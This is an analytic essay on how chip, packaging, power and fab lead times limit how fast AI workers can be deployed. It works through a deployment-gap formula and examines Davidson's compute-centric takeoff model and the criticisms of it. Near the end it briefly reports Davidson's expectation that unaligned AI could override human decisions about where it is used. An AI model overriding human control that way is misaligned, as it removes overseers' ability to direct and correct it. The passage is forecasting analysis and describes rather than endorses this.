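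A few steps have to wait for others. Engineers can't install lithography machines before the clean room is ready, and yields can't rise until the machines are working. Each wafer then has to pass through the fab before packaging, and the finished accelerators need a building and power. Suppliers also often wait voluntarily. TSMC checks the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings and racks, because it doesn't want its chips to end up in a warehouse. By October it had sent its own teams to look at construction and power supply in the United States, and they found that the cloud companies were well prepared. Serious delays would have given TSMC a reason to slow its own expansion, even though nothing physical would have prevented it from building fabs.

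The scarcest input limits accelerator output. Suppose, for illustration, that the world can produce enough wafers for 12 million accelerators a year, enough memory for 10 million and enough packaging for 8 million. Output is then 8 million. If packaging capacity grows by half, to 12 million, output rises only to 10 million because memory becomes the limit.

Reports from the same year can therefore name different bottlenecks without contradicting each other. The Daily Star's *How Big Tech's $630b AI splurge will fall short* argues that technology companies will struggle to turn their 2026 budgets into working data centers. In May Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there weren't enough chips to fill the data centers then under construction. In July Wei named packaging as a bottleneck. TSMC said that month that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans,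 but in October it called equipment supply tight.

New uses of AI can also move the bottleneck. AI agents rely heavily on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that coordinate their work. Morgan Stanley estimates that agentic systems need one CPU for every GPU, compared with one for every 12 in chatbot-style systems. Many of those CPUs come from the same advanced production lines as AI accelerators, and Wei said that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafers between the two kinds of chip.

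The main limit on supply also depends on the forecast horizon. Over the next few months, supply comes almost entirely from factories that are already running. Over two or three years, companies can add data centers and packaging capacity and upgrade fabs, so the limit is more likely to be a lack of new fabs, or of power equipment they didn't order in time. Over five years or more, they can expand almost everything, and the limit becomes how much suppliers are willing to build.

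### Why suppliers expand more slowly than their customers spend

Suppliers have so far been much more cautious than the companies that buy from them. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, an earlier version of the May article, reported that the five largest cloud companies planned to spend 190% more on capital investment in 2026 than in 2024. The increase was 45% for the roughly 50 largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. By May the cloud companies' plans had grown further, and the suppliers were set to invest less than a third as much as the cloud companies.

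The difference in spending growth between cloud companies and their suppliers is better evidence of a shortage than the difference in dollars. Suppliers don't need to match their customers dollar for dollar, because a cloud company's budget mostly buys finished equipment, at prices that include the profits of every company in the supply chain, while a fab produces chips for many years. TSMC's capital spending from 2023 to 2025 totaled $101 billion, and its revenue in 2026 alone should be about $176 billion. But supply falls short of demand at several links in the chain, so suppliers have invested too little to meet current demand.

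This is partly because suppliers don't fully believe their customers' forecasts. Wei said in July that every customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". That can happen if each customer sincerely expects to win a larger share of the same market, since their forecasts can then add up to more than the market. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and builds for that.

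The costs of a mistake also differ. A cloud company that orders too few chips can order more next quarter if supply is available, but a chipmaker that builds too much has an expensive, half-empty fab for years. The chipmaker also has to decide three to five years before the fab reaches full output. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then, which makes it hard to plan a fab that opens in 2029.

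TSMC also faces less pressure from competitors than its customers do. A chip designer can't switch manufacturers quickly. Wei estimates that it takes about five years to choose a technology, test it, prepare the capacity and ramp it up. Elon Musk wants to avoid this dependence with his own chip plant, the Terafab, but The Economist thought it unlikely to start production before 2028. In October TSMC was discussing a partnership with the Terafab project.

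TSMC is reluctant to raise prices sharply despite strong demand. Wei said that a sudden four- or fivefold increase would ruin his customers. That restraint keeps demand high and gives TSMC less reason to expand quickly than a price spike would. Memory makers have behaved differently. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company with an 86% gross margin, and memory makers' orders at ASML are growing fastest. Higher prices would be expected to encourage faster expansion, though the match here may be partly a coincidence.

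Suppliers are becoming less cautious. In July, TSMC raised its planned 2026 capital spending from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. According to 张, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion on average for 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion. However, Huang said in April that TSMC expected its revenue to keep growing faster than its capital spending over the next several years. Packaging, which Wei named as the limit in July, shares 10–20% of the 2026 budget with testing, masks and other items, so TSMC is spending much less on it than on fabs. This doesn't show that TSMC is neglecting packaging, since packaging plants may be cheaper.

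### A tenfold expansion begun in October 2026

Suppose a group of companies decides today to multiply the world's compute stock by ten, and has the money but no reserved places in any queue. The table uses the lead times above to show how long it would take to build new production lines and the sites to house their chips. The last step for the chips combines about three months in the fab with the three to six months that Epoch AI allows between a chip's sale and its operation.

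| Stage | Can start | Takes | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering lithography machines | Now | 12–18 months, plus the queue | 2028 or later |
| Building the fabs | Now | 2–3 years | Oct 2028 – Oct 2029 |
| Ramping up to full output | When the fabs are ready | 1–2 years | Oct 2029 – Oct 2031 |
| Processing wafers and installing the chips | At full output | 6–9 months | Apr 2030 – Jul 2032 |
| Building data centers | Now | 1–3 years | Oct 2027 – Oct 2029 |
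| Getting power equipment | Now | 2–5 years | Oct 2028 – Oct 2031 |

The critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, runs through the fabs and takes 3.5 to almost 6 years. The first chips would come earlier, between about April 2029 and July 2030, because the fabs would sell chips while ramping up production. Lithography machines don't lengthen the path if they arrive by the time the clean rooms are ready, but they could easily be late because demand exceeds supply in both 2027 and 2028. The data centers have at least some slack, but power may have none. If the fabs took the shortest time and the power equipment took five years, finished chips would sit unused for 18 months.

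AI companies can add compute before newly planned fabs open, because plants already running or under construction keep adding to the stock of chips. If that stock triples over the next year, those plants will have added twice today's stock. When the total reaches ten times today's stock then depends on how fast production grows from that annual rate.

| Growth in annual production after the first year | Stock reaches ten times today's |
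|---|---|
| Triples every year, which continues the recent trend | November 2028 |
| Doubles every year | Early 2029 |
| 55% a year, near TSMC's January forecast for its AI revenue | August 2029 |
| A third a year, like ASML's planned EUV output | December 2029 |
| None | Spring 2031 |

These dates ignore chips that owners retire. The rows for 55% and a third use revenue and machine output as crude proxies for compute, and are probably too pessimistic because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and per wafer. Wei also said in July that AI demand was stronger than the January forecast. But the first-year assumption is optimistic if memory or packaging stays in short supply. A date in 2029 looks most likely, when fabs started today would only be beginning to ship chips.

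If the fabs already under construction stay on schedule, the timing of this tenfold expansion therefore depends not on new fabs but on what the companies still have to start, mainly data centers and power. A large data center begun now should be ready by late 2029, but a turbine with a five-year wait would not. Fabs begun in October 2026 would matter mostly for the next tenfold expansion. If the companies wait to see how AI sells in 2029 before building new fabs, those fabs wouldn't reach full output until 2032 at the earliest.

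## Writing the hardware lag as an equation

Lead times alone don't give the deployment gap. Chips ordered before the arrival date keep coming after it, and better software lets each chip run more AI workers. A short equation combines these effects. At any moment,

AI workers = compute stock × software efficiency / runtime need

The compute stock here counts only the chips that run AI workers. Runtime need stays fixed at its value on the arrival date because all later compute savings are counted in software efficiency, which equals 1 on that date.

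Suppose the stock grows at a steady rate h and software efficiency at a steady rate s. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 2.2-fold growth a year means a rate of ln 2.2, or 0.79. After t years the workforce is its starting size times e^((h + s)t). Setting that equal to the target and solving for t gives

deployment gap = ln(target workforce / starting workforce) / (h + s)

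In the earlier example, a training cluster can run one million AI workers. If the target is 100 million, the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.61. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a rate of 0.79. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year, a rate of 1.10. The two rates add up to 1.89, so the gap is 4.61 / 1.89, or about 2.4 years. With no software gains, it is 4.61 / 0.79, or about 5.8 years.

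Because the formula takes a logarithm, large errors in the number of workers cause fairly small errors in the date. If the cluster could run only 100,000 workers, the gap would grow by 1.2 years with the software gains and by 2.9 years without them.

A common assumption is that compute grows steadily with no delivery delay. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how growing compute affects agreements to restrain AI, the installed stock doubles every six months, or fourfold a year. Epoch AI measured slower growth in the world's raw compute, at 2.6-fold a year. In May 2026, it also estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. The table shows the gap for a hundredfold increase in workers at each rate.

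| Hardware growth per year | Gap with no software gains | Gap with threefold software gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold (OpenAI's spending, 2024–25) | 5.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.6-fold (world compute capacity) | 4.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 3.4-fold (world capacity at fixed model size) | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Fourfold (*Agreements Have a Clock*) | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |

Hardware growth has a large effect on the gap if software doesn't improve, but if software improves threefold a year, varying the hardware growth rate across its whole range changes the gap by only about seven months.

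Owners can also add workers in a single step by moving chips from other uses. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the shares of compute that go to customers, capability research and safety research add up to one, so a lab that already gives half its compute to customers can at most double that amount. A lab can also take a larger share of the world's chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-center AI chips at any time. Going from 10% to 40% would give one company four times the workforce and shorten its gap by 0.7 years with the software gains, or 1.8 years without them. The world would gain less, because some of those chips were probably already running AI workers for somebody else.

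### Orders that wait for the threshold

The basic formula assumes that arrival doesn't change what companies order. A system that can do most jobs would presumably lead them to order far more hardware, but none of the extra hardware would arrive for some time. Call that delay the response lag, L. For the first L years the stock keeps growing at its old rate h₁, thanks to orders already in the pipeline and the usual new ones. After that it grows at a faster rate h₂. The gap becomes

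deployment gap = [ln(target / starting workforce) + (h₂ − h₁) × L] / (h₂ + s)

If the workforce reaches the target in less than L years, the extra orders arrive too late to matter, so the basic formula still applies.

If software doesn't improve and hardware grows 2.2-fold a year during a three-year lag and fourfold a year afterwards, one million workers become 10.6 million by the end of the lag. Growing another 9.4-fold, to 100 million, takes 1.6 more years, so the gap is about 4.6 years. It would be 3.3 years if the extra hardware arrived immediately and 5.8 years if nobody ordered any.

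A three-year lag therefore delays the target by about 1.3 years in this example. Each year of lag adds only 0.43 years because existing orders keep arriving in the meantime. A forecaster who adds a fab's full lead time to the arrival date will overestimate the delay, unless the stock would otherwise have stopped growing.

If software also improves threefold a year, the workforce reaches 100 million after 2.4 years, more than six months before the extra hardware arrives. The extra orders therefore affect only larger targets, and only slightly at first. The gap for a billion workers would be 3.5 years with the extra orders and 3.7 years without them.

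### Early arrival through heavy runtime compute

In the earlier example, a developer reached the 10²⁸ threshold early with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by giving each worker 100 times the runtime compute, so the cluster could run only 1,000 workers. Reaching 100 million workers requires a 100,000-fold increase. If the developer never trained a bigger model, that would take 6.1 years with hardware growing 2.2-fold and software improving threefold each year.

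Developers will probably keep scaling up training. If training compute grows along with the stock, effective training compute rises 6.6-fold a year and reaches 10²⁸ FLOP after 1.2 years. The earlier estimate of almost two years counted only physical compute. By then the cluster has ten times the effective compute and each worker needs one-hundredth as much, so the workforce has grown 1,000-fold, to a million. Reaching 100 million workers takes another 2.4 years, for a total gap of about 3.7 years.

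That is 1.2 years longer than the gap in the ordinary case, but the substitution date is the same. Suppose the 10²⁸ run finishes at the start of 2032. Heavy thinking brings arrival forward to October 2030. Either way, at the start of 2032 the developer has the same chips, the same software and a model trained on 10²⁸ FLOP, so it has a million AI workers then and 100 million in June 2034. Thinking longer gives the developer a small number of AI workers sooner but doesn't change how many it has from 2032 on.

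Adding the ordinary gap of 2.4 years to the early arrival date of October 2030 gives March 2033, which is 15 months too soon.

The early system can still bring substitution forward if it leads companies to order more hardware. With no software gains, the tenfold growth in training compute would take 2.9 years, almost exactly as long as the three-year response lag. If the first 1,000 AI workers led companies to order more hardware immediately, it would start arriving just as the ordinary threshold was reached, and the workforce would reach 100 million about 1.3 years earlier than if the companies had waited. It is unclear whether 1,000 slow, expensive AI workers would lead companies to spend that much.

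### Fixed shifts and time-to-build models

The simplest way to model a delay is a fixed shift, in which the stock running today equals the total the world had bought by L years ago. This comes close to Epoch AI's estimates of how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. That total had tripled in a year, so a three-month shift divides it by 3^0.25 and gives 15 million, compared with Epoch AI's 16 million. A six-month shift gives 11.5 million, compared with 12 million.

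When growth is steady, a fixed delay makes the stock smaller but doesn't change how fast it grows. A forecast that starts from chips already running includes the delay, so subtracting it would count it twice. The delay needs separate treatment only when growth in orders speeds up or slows down, as in the response-lag formula.

A fixed shift leaves out the work in progress. Economists have included it since Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, built a model of the American economy in which new capital takes several quarters to construct. Their model tracks projects by how far they are from completion:

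capital next quarter = (1 − δ) × capital now + projects in their last quarter

projects with j quarters left next quarter = projects with j + 1 quarters left now

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each quarter. Projects take four quarters, and companies pay a quarter of the cost in each. Suppose companies go from starting 20 projects a quarter to starting 40. Counting each project's full cost as 1, spending rises from 20 to 25 in the first quarter, then to 30, 35 and 40. Completions stay at 20 for all four quarters and then jump to 40. A surge in AI capital spending is therefore a poor guide to how many workers the chips can run this year, because the stock for the next few quarters depends almost entirely on projects already under way.

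Spending can also lag behind decisions. Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, point out that investment projects usually begin with a cheap planning phase, about a third of the total time, in which companies draw up designs, arrange financing and get permits. One set of industrial projects from 1960 took 22 months on average, including seven months of planning before construction. If AI data centers were similar, a company that had planned in advance would cut its response lag from 22 months to 15 at small expense.

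Prescott and Kydland compared building times of one quarter and four quarters and found that business cycles looked much the same. That is weak evidence about AI, because ordinary capital grows slowly. A one-year delay leaves a stock that grows by 3% a year about 3% smaller than it would otherwise be. The compute stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate the same delay leaves it two-thirds smaller.

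Millar (2005) found in aggregate American data that investment takes at least four quarters to respond to a change in technology, and that productive capacity can take up to eight quarters more. Three years is therefore a reasonable response lag for ordinary industry, but it is short for an expansion that depends on new fabs, which take 3.5 to almost 6 years to reach full output and get their chips running.

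Real projects also vary in how long they take. *AI for AI* (2026) models the building of power supply for data centers. The owner chooses how quickly new generating capacity tends to be finished, but the completion dates are random. Randomness can lengthen the average wait when a site needs several things at once. If chips and a power connection each take two years on average, the two waits are independent, and the chance that either wait ends in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted, the site waits three years on average for both. A forecaster who uses the average lead time of the slowest input would put the start of operations a year too early.

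### Epoch AI's trillion-dollar cluster

In a fixed shift, as in Prescott and Kydland's model, a project takes the same time however large the total expansion is. For its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI instead used its own estimate that lead times grow by a year with each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute. Growth of 2.2-fold a year would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI argued that longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

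Adding one year of lead time for each tenfold increase in spending gives a delay shorter than five years. At 2.2-fold growth a year, spending takes 5.3 years to rise 67-fold from $15 billion to $1 trillion, from mid-2025 to late 2030. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold increases, so the added lead time is 1.8 years and the cluster arrives in 2032. A five-year delay would require lead times to rise by 2.7 years per tenfold increase.

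The article is also inconsistent about how much lead times grow. Near the end, Epoch AI says lead times might plausibly rise "by 4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, which implies a central estimate of eight months. That rate adds only 1.2 years.

The 2035 date makes more sense if longer lead times slow the growth rate itself. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in stages, waiting to see what each investment earns before paying for the next. Suppose each stage multiplies compute by 2.2 and takes one year now, and stages get a year longer for each tenfold increase. When the stock is ten times larger, a stage takes two years and growth has slowed to about 1.5-fold a year. The delays accumulate according to

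extra delay = a × (log₁₀ R)² / (2 × log₁₀ 2.2)

where a is the added lead time per tenfold, in years, and R is the total increase. With a equal to 1 and R equal to 67, the extra delay is 4.9 years and the cluster arrives in late 2035. The table compares the two readings.

| Added lead time per tenfold | Delay added once | Each stage waits for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | mid-2031 | mid-2032 |
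| 8 months | early 2032 | early 2034 |
| 1 year | late 2032 | late 2035 |

Epoch AI's date therefore holds only if investors finish each stage before starting the next, stages take only a year today, and each tenfold increase adds a full year.

The one-year stage is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that projects at the $10–30 billion scale take two to three years. OpenAI could still have grown its compute 2.2-fold a year with such projects by overlapping them or making each one larger. If a stage takes 2.5 years today and multiplies compute about sevenfold, one extra year lengthens it by 40%, compared with 100% for a one-year stage. The total delay is then 1.9 years, close to the result of simple addition.

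The starting growth rate may also be too low. Epoch AI calculated the 2.2-fold rate from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. In 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's data-center power had tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that its computing power had grown faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips are more efficient. If spending grew threefold a year, the trend would reach a trillion dollars in 2029. Computing power is the right measure for counting AI workers, since two chips of the same price can run very different numbers of workers.

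There is some evidence that growth in the world's AI hardware has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But 2023 included the rush that followed ChatGPT and the launch of the H100. Any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant, and may be a lull before Nvidia's next chips ship in volume. So far we can't tell from the data whether growth slowed because lead times increase with scale or because it returned to trend after the 2023 rush.

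### How fast software makes chips go further

In the worked cases, threefold software gains shorten the gap more than any of the hardware changes. Software gains apply to every installed chip that can run the new software, while better chips help only through new purchases. Suppose chips sold next year turn out twice as fast as expected. A stock that was going to triple would instead grow fivefold, making the workforce 67% larger than planned. A stock that was going to grow by 10% would instead grow by 20%, making the workforce only 9% larger. Doubling software efficiency would double the workforce in either case.

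In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which reduces the time chips spend waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times on the same hardware. A company can make this gain only once, so a steady yearly rate of improvement requires a steady supply of new ideas.

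Gundlach and colleagues derived the threefold estimate from token prices. They collected the lowest available prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, they estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and part from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anybody can run and which therefore sell near cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

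Using the full price decline in the gap formula would count hardware twice, because cheaper chips already contribute to the growth of the hardware stock. With 2.2-fold hardware growth, a tenfold yearly price decline would give a gap of 1.5 years, compared with 2.4 years using the threefold figure.

Other estimates of how fast prices fall are much higher, including one of 10- to 1,000-fold a year by Cottier and colleagues (2025), which Gundlach and colleagues cite. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues measured the price of a token, while newer reasoning models use many more tokens per task. Their data also start earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and cover fewer models. The cost of a whole task is closer to what the workforce equation needs.

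The rate also varies with ability. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. A system that had just reached the threshold would be at the top of the range, so its running costs might fall quickly at first. If software gains were tenfold in the first year and threefold a year afterwards, the gap would be about 1.8 years. This is speculative because the fast declines came from models near the frontier on one test, and the price declines partly reflect competition.

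Customers may also want more capable models over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the newest models on these tests rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. If compute needs rose in step with price, even threefold growth would outpace a compute stock growing 2.2-fold a year, and the number of AI workers based on the newest model would shrink. Substitution requires only enough ability to do a fixed list of work, so the cost at fixed ability is the better guide, but competition could still push employers toward the newest model.

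*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) shows that the savings come from new models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the posted price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose by about as much. Ability per dollar improved because companies released more capable models at similar prices, so the gains came in the months when new models came out. These are list prices, which can stay high when chips are scarce even if costs fall. Still, most of the software gain seems to reach users through new models, so a developer that stopped training to run more AI workers would probably lose much of it.

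Estimates of training efficiency measure something different, though forecasts often use them for both purposes. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 a year. The range is wide partly because ability is hard to hold constant. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to do so by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A single scale can still mislead, because some models are better at code and others at images. Reducing training compute mainly brings the arrival date forward. It shortens the deployment gap only if it also reduces the compute needed to run the model.

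Software gains may also depend on hardware growth, in which case the formula's h and s would not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Over that period, the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. The 88% figure is partly an extrapolation, and it concerns training.

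If running costs behave the same way, the gap is more sensitive to hardware than the table of growth rates suggests. Suppose threefold software gains depend on 4.1-fold growth in training compute, and shrink in proportion as that growth rate falls. When training compute grows only 2.2-fold a year, software improves about 1.9-fold, and the gap for a hundredfold increase in workers is 3.3 years instead of 2.4. If developers stopped increasing training compute and used all new chips to run AI workers, software gains would stop and the gap would return to 5.8 years.

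## The compute-centric takeoff model and its hardware delay

The formulas above take the growth of hardware and software as given. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the 2023 extension of Cotra's report, calculates both from research spending, with AI doing part of the research as it improves. The model also checks whether the world has enough compute to run the AI it has trained, as Davidson explains in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

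Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, a period he calls takeoff. A cognitive task is any work that a person could do remotely or that happens in the brain, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the handling of the pipes. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if companies could profitably hand it over after less than a year of reorganizing and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it.

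### How the simulation works

The model sets a separate training threshold for each share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. By default, AI that can do all of them needs 10³⁶ effective FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms, and AI that can do 20% needs 10³². Davidson calls this 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap. The evidence for its size is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which gives a gap of about 10⁵. The link between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap of only about 10². He thought anything from 10 to 10⁸ was plausible.

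At each step, the simulation calculates the size of the largest training run:

effective training compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

It compares the result with the thresholds to find which tasks AI can do, then updates all three factors.

Spending speeds up once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up". Global spending on compute then doubles about every three years, and the largest training run takes a rising share of all compute until that share reaches a cap of around 10%. Davidson based the three-year doubling partly on how long fabs take to build, so the growth rate already includes some of the construction delay.

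Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending rises slowly even when annual budgets jump, so after wake-up FLOP per dollar at first doubles only every three years. For software, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces roughly 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and efficiency doubles every 2.2 years.

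AI then speeds up the research. If it automates a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI workers on the automated tasks would multiply output by up to 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 75% speeds it up by a factor of 4 to 64. Even at full automation, the speedup is limited because hardware research also needs laboratory equipment and software research needs compute for experiments.

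*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes the model as three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each turns capital, labor and effective compute into output, which determines how much capital, compute and automation the next step starts with. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a public version with adjustable inputs. With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the work and about five if it contributes.

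### When too few chips stop automation

The model counts a task as automated only when the largest training run has reached the threshold for that task and there is enough runtime compute for AI to match the output of the people who do it now. Suppose AI can do a task that employs 10 million people, but there is only enough compute available for 2 million AI workers. The task stays with humans until the AI workforce grows fivefold. At the growth rates that Davidson assumes just after wake-up, about 1.6-fold a year for compute and 1.4-fold for software, that takes roughly two years.

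This rarely happens with the default inputs. By default, an AI that can do every task needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run in the model. By the starting-workforce formula, a cluster that completes a 10³⁶ FLOP training run in 10⁷ seconds could run about six trillion such AIs. Davidson's report uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second instead and gets about ten trillion. Both calculations apply software gains equally to training and running, as the model does.

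The table applies the formula to the other thresholds in the model's code. The last column multiplies the same share by the world's 3.6 billion workers. This estimate is crude because Davidson weights tasks by value and leaves out physical work.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Training threshold (effective FLOP) | AI workers on the training cluster | Human workers to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 22 million | 180 million |
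| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 83 million | 360 million |
| 20% | 10³² | 600 million | 720 million |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 31 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 6 trillion | 3.6 billion |

The training cluster alone would be too small in the first three rows. But it is at most about a tenth of the world's compute, and the world's total compute would be enough in every row. Easier tasks also need less runtime compute than the table assumes. So hardware is tightest early in takeoff and abundant by the end. Davidson reports that counting runtime compute usually changes the length of takeoff by less than a year.

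The abundance of AI workers depends on the high threshold. Davidson also ran the model with a median threshold of 10³¹ FLOP, at which the cluster could run only 60 million workers that can do everything. One early user of the public version entered a threshold of 3 × 10²⁹, which gives 1.8 million. Davidson warned that below 10²⁸ there might be too few AI workers even to speed up research much. At 10²⁸ the formula gives 60,000 AI workers, and he estimated that tens of thousands of people were then working on advanced AI software.

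Developers could also use up the surplus by letting models think longer. In Davidson's example, a developer trains on 10³⁴ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ and has enough compute to run 100 billion of the full-sized AI workers. Each worker trained on less compute needs 100 times as much to run, so the developer gets the output of one billion. Davidson thought this trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and would bring the best-guess date forward by about five years.

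At that exchange rate, though, a 1,000-fold smaller run leaves the equivalent of only six million human workers on the training cluster, or perhaps 60 million on all the world's compute. A developer could shrink the run about 40-fold and still match all 3.6 billion human workers on its own cluster, or about 130-fold with all the world's compute. If the run were smaller still, AI could do every task, but people would keep doing many of them until companies installed more chips.

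### The one-year delay

The model's explicit hardware delay applies only to better chips. When research finds a way to get more FLOP per dollar, buyers benefit about a year later. Davidson explained in an online comment that the year is an average over improvements that existing fabs can make and improvements that need new ones. He agreed that the delay could be much longer if the companies that make fab equipment also had to build factories. The model has no further delay for producing chips in volume or for building data centers.

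New chips still take time to make up much of the compute stock, because the model adds each year's production to the chips already installed. Suppose a new chip gives twice the FLOP per dollar, and chip output, measured in FLOP per second, grows 1.6-fold a year. The new chips would make up half the stock about 11 months after they went on sale, or nearly two years after the research behind them. If output tripled every year, as the AI compute stock did in 2025, they would reach half the stock in four or five months.

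The delay has little effect while research is slow but a large one once AI speeds it up. The table gives the median doubling times in Davidson's simulations. Its last column shows how far the latest designs would be ahead of the chips on sale if that pace held for a year.

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Software efficiency doubles in | Lead of designs over chips on sale |
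|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 10-fold |

A one-year delay looks too short for anything that needs a new fab, which takes 3.5 to almost 6 years. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, so a chip design invented at the start that needed a new fab would mostly reach data centers after takeoff was over. Only improvements that suit existing or upgraded fabs would help during takeoff. Davidson agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware. The model puts new algorithms to work without delay.

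### Three years for capability, ten for deployment

Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth longer than 12.5. The median year of full automation was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly later median year, 2045, and a slightly longer median takeoff, 3.6 years, so the results evidently changed a little between versions. Davidson then adjusted the results by judgment for what the model leaves out, and ended with a median takeoff of three years and a 20% chance of more than ten.

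These three years cover only what AI could readily automate. In a separate, similarly titled post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. This estimate is for aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend.

He expected the longer period because he thought that companies would be slow to adopt AI, as they were with computers, that workers and organizations facing replacement would try to block it, and that people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. None of these reasons concerns chips. He wasn't confident in the figure, because a lab might keep its best AI for its own research and then release something far more capable all at once, or a superhuman AI might quickly persuade regulators to allow wider use. If AI were not aligned,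 he expected its impact to grow faster than its capabilities, because it could override human decisions about where to use it.

The model assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, which Davidson lists among its main limitations. He said this assumption probably makes the model's economic growth rates too high. A lag could also delay full automation, since early AI would start helping with research later. He expected the lag to be short in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers to win over.

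### Criticisms and replies

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer asked Davidson to model deployment delays explicitly. Davidson had allowed for them indirectly by narrowing the effective FLOP gap, reasoning that if it is hard to reorganize a firm around partial automation, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks must already be quite close to AI that can do them all. The reviewer replied that this can give the right length of takeoff with the wrong path. Software progress can only run away, with each improvement speeding up the next, if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks toward zero. Davidson answered that better AI may shorten the delay, but he did not model that. The objection is even stronger for hardware, because a delay of a year or more limits how quickly one generation of chips can help design the next.

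The same reviewer thought Davidson had misread the evidence for the gap. In the reviewer's view, the compute needed to go from a weak to a strong player of a single game is poor evidence of the difference between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy, and comparisons across different kinds of task are more relevant and set a minimum for the gap. A wider gap would make takeoff slower, but the reviewer still expected a faster and earlier takeoff than Davidson did, because new algorithmic tricks might get around the need for compute.

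The reviewer also objected that the tradeoff between training and runtime compute was switched off, although the results were very sensitive to it. The published report includes the tradeoff and lists it among the reasons its median date is ten years earlier than Cotra's.

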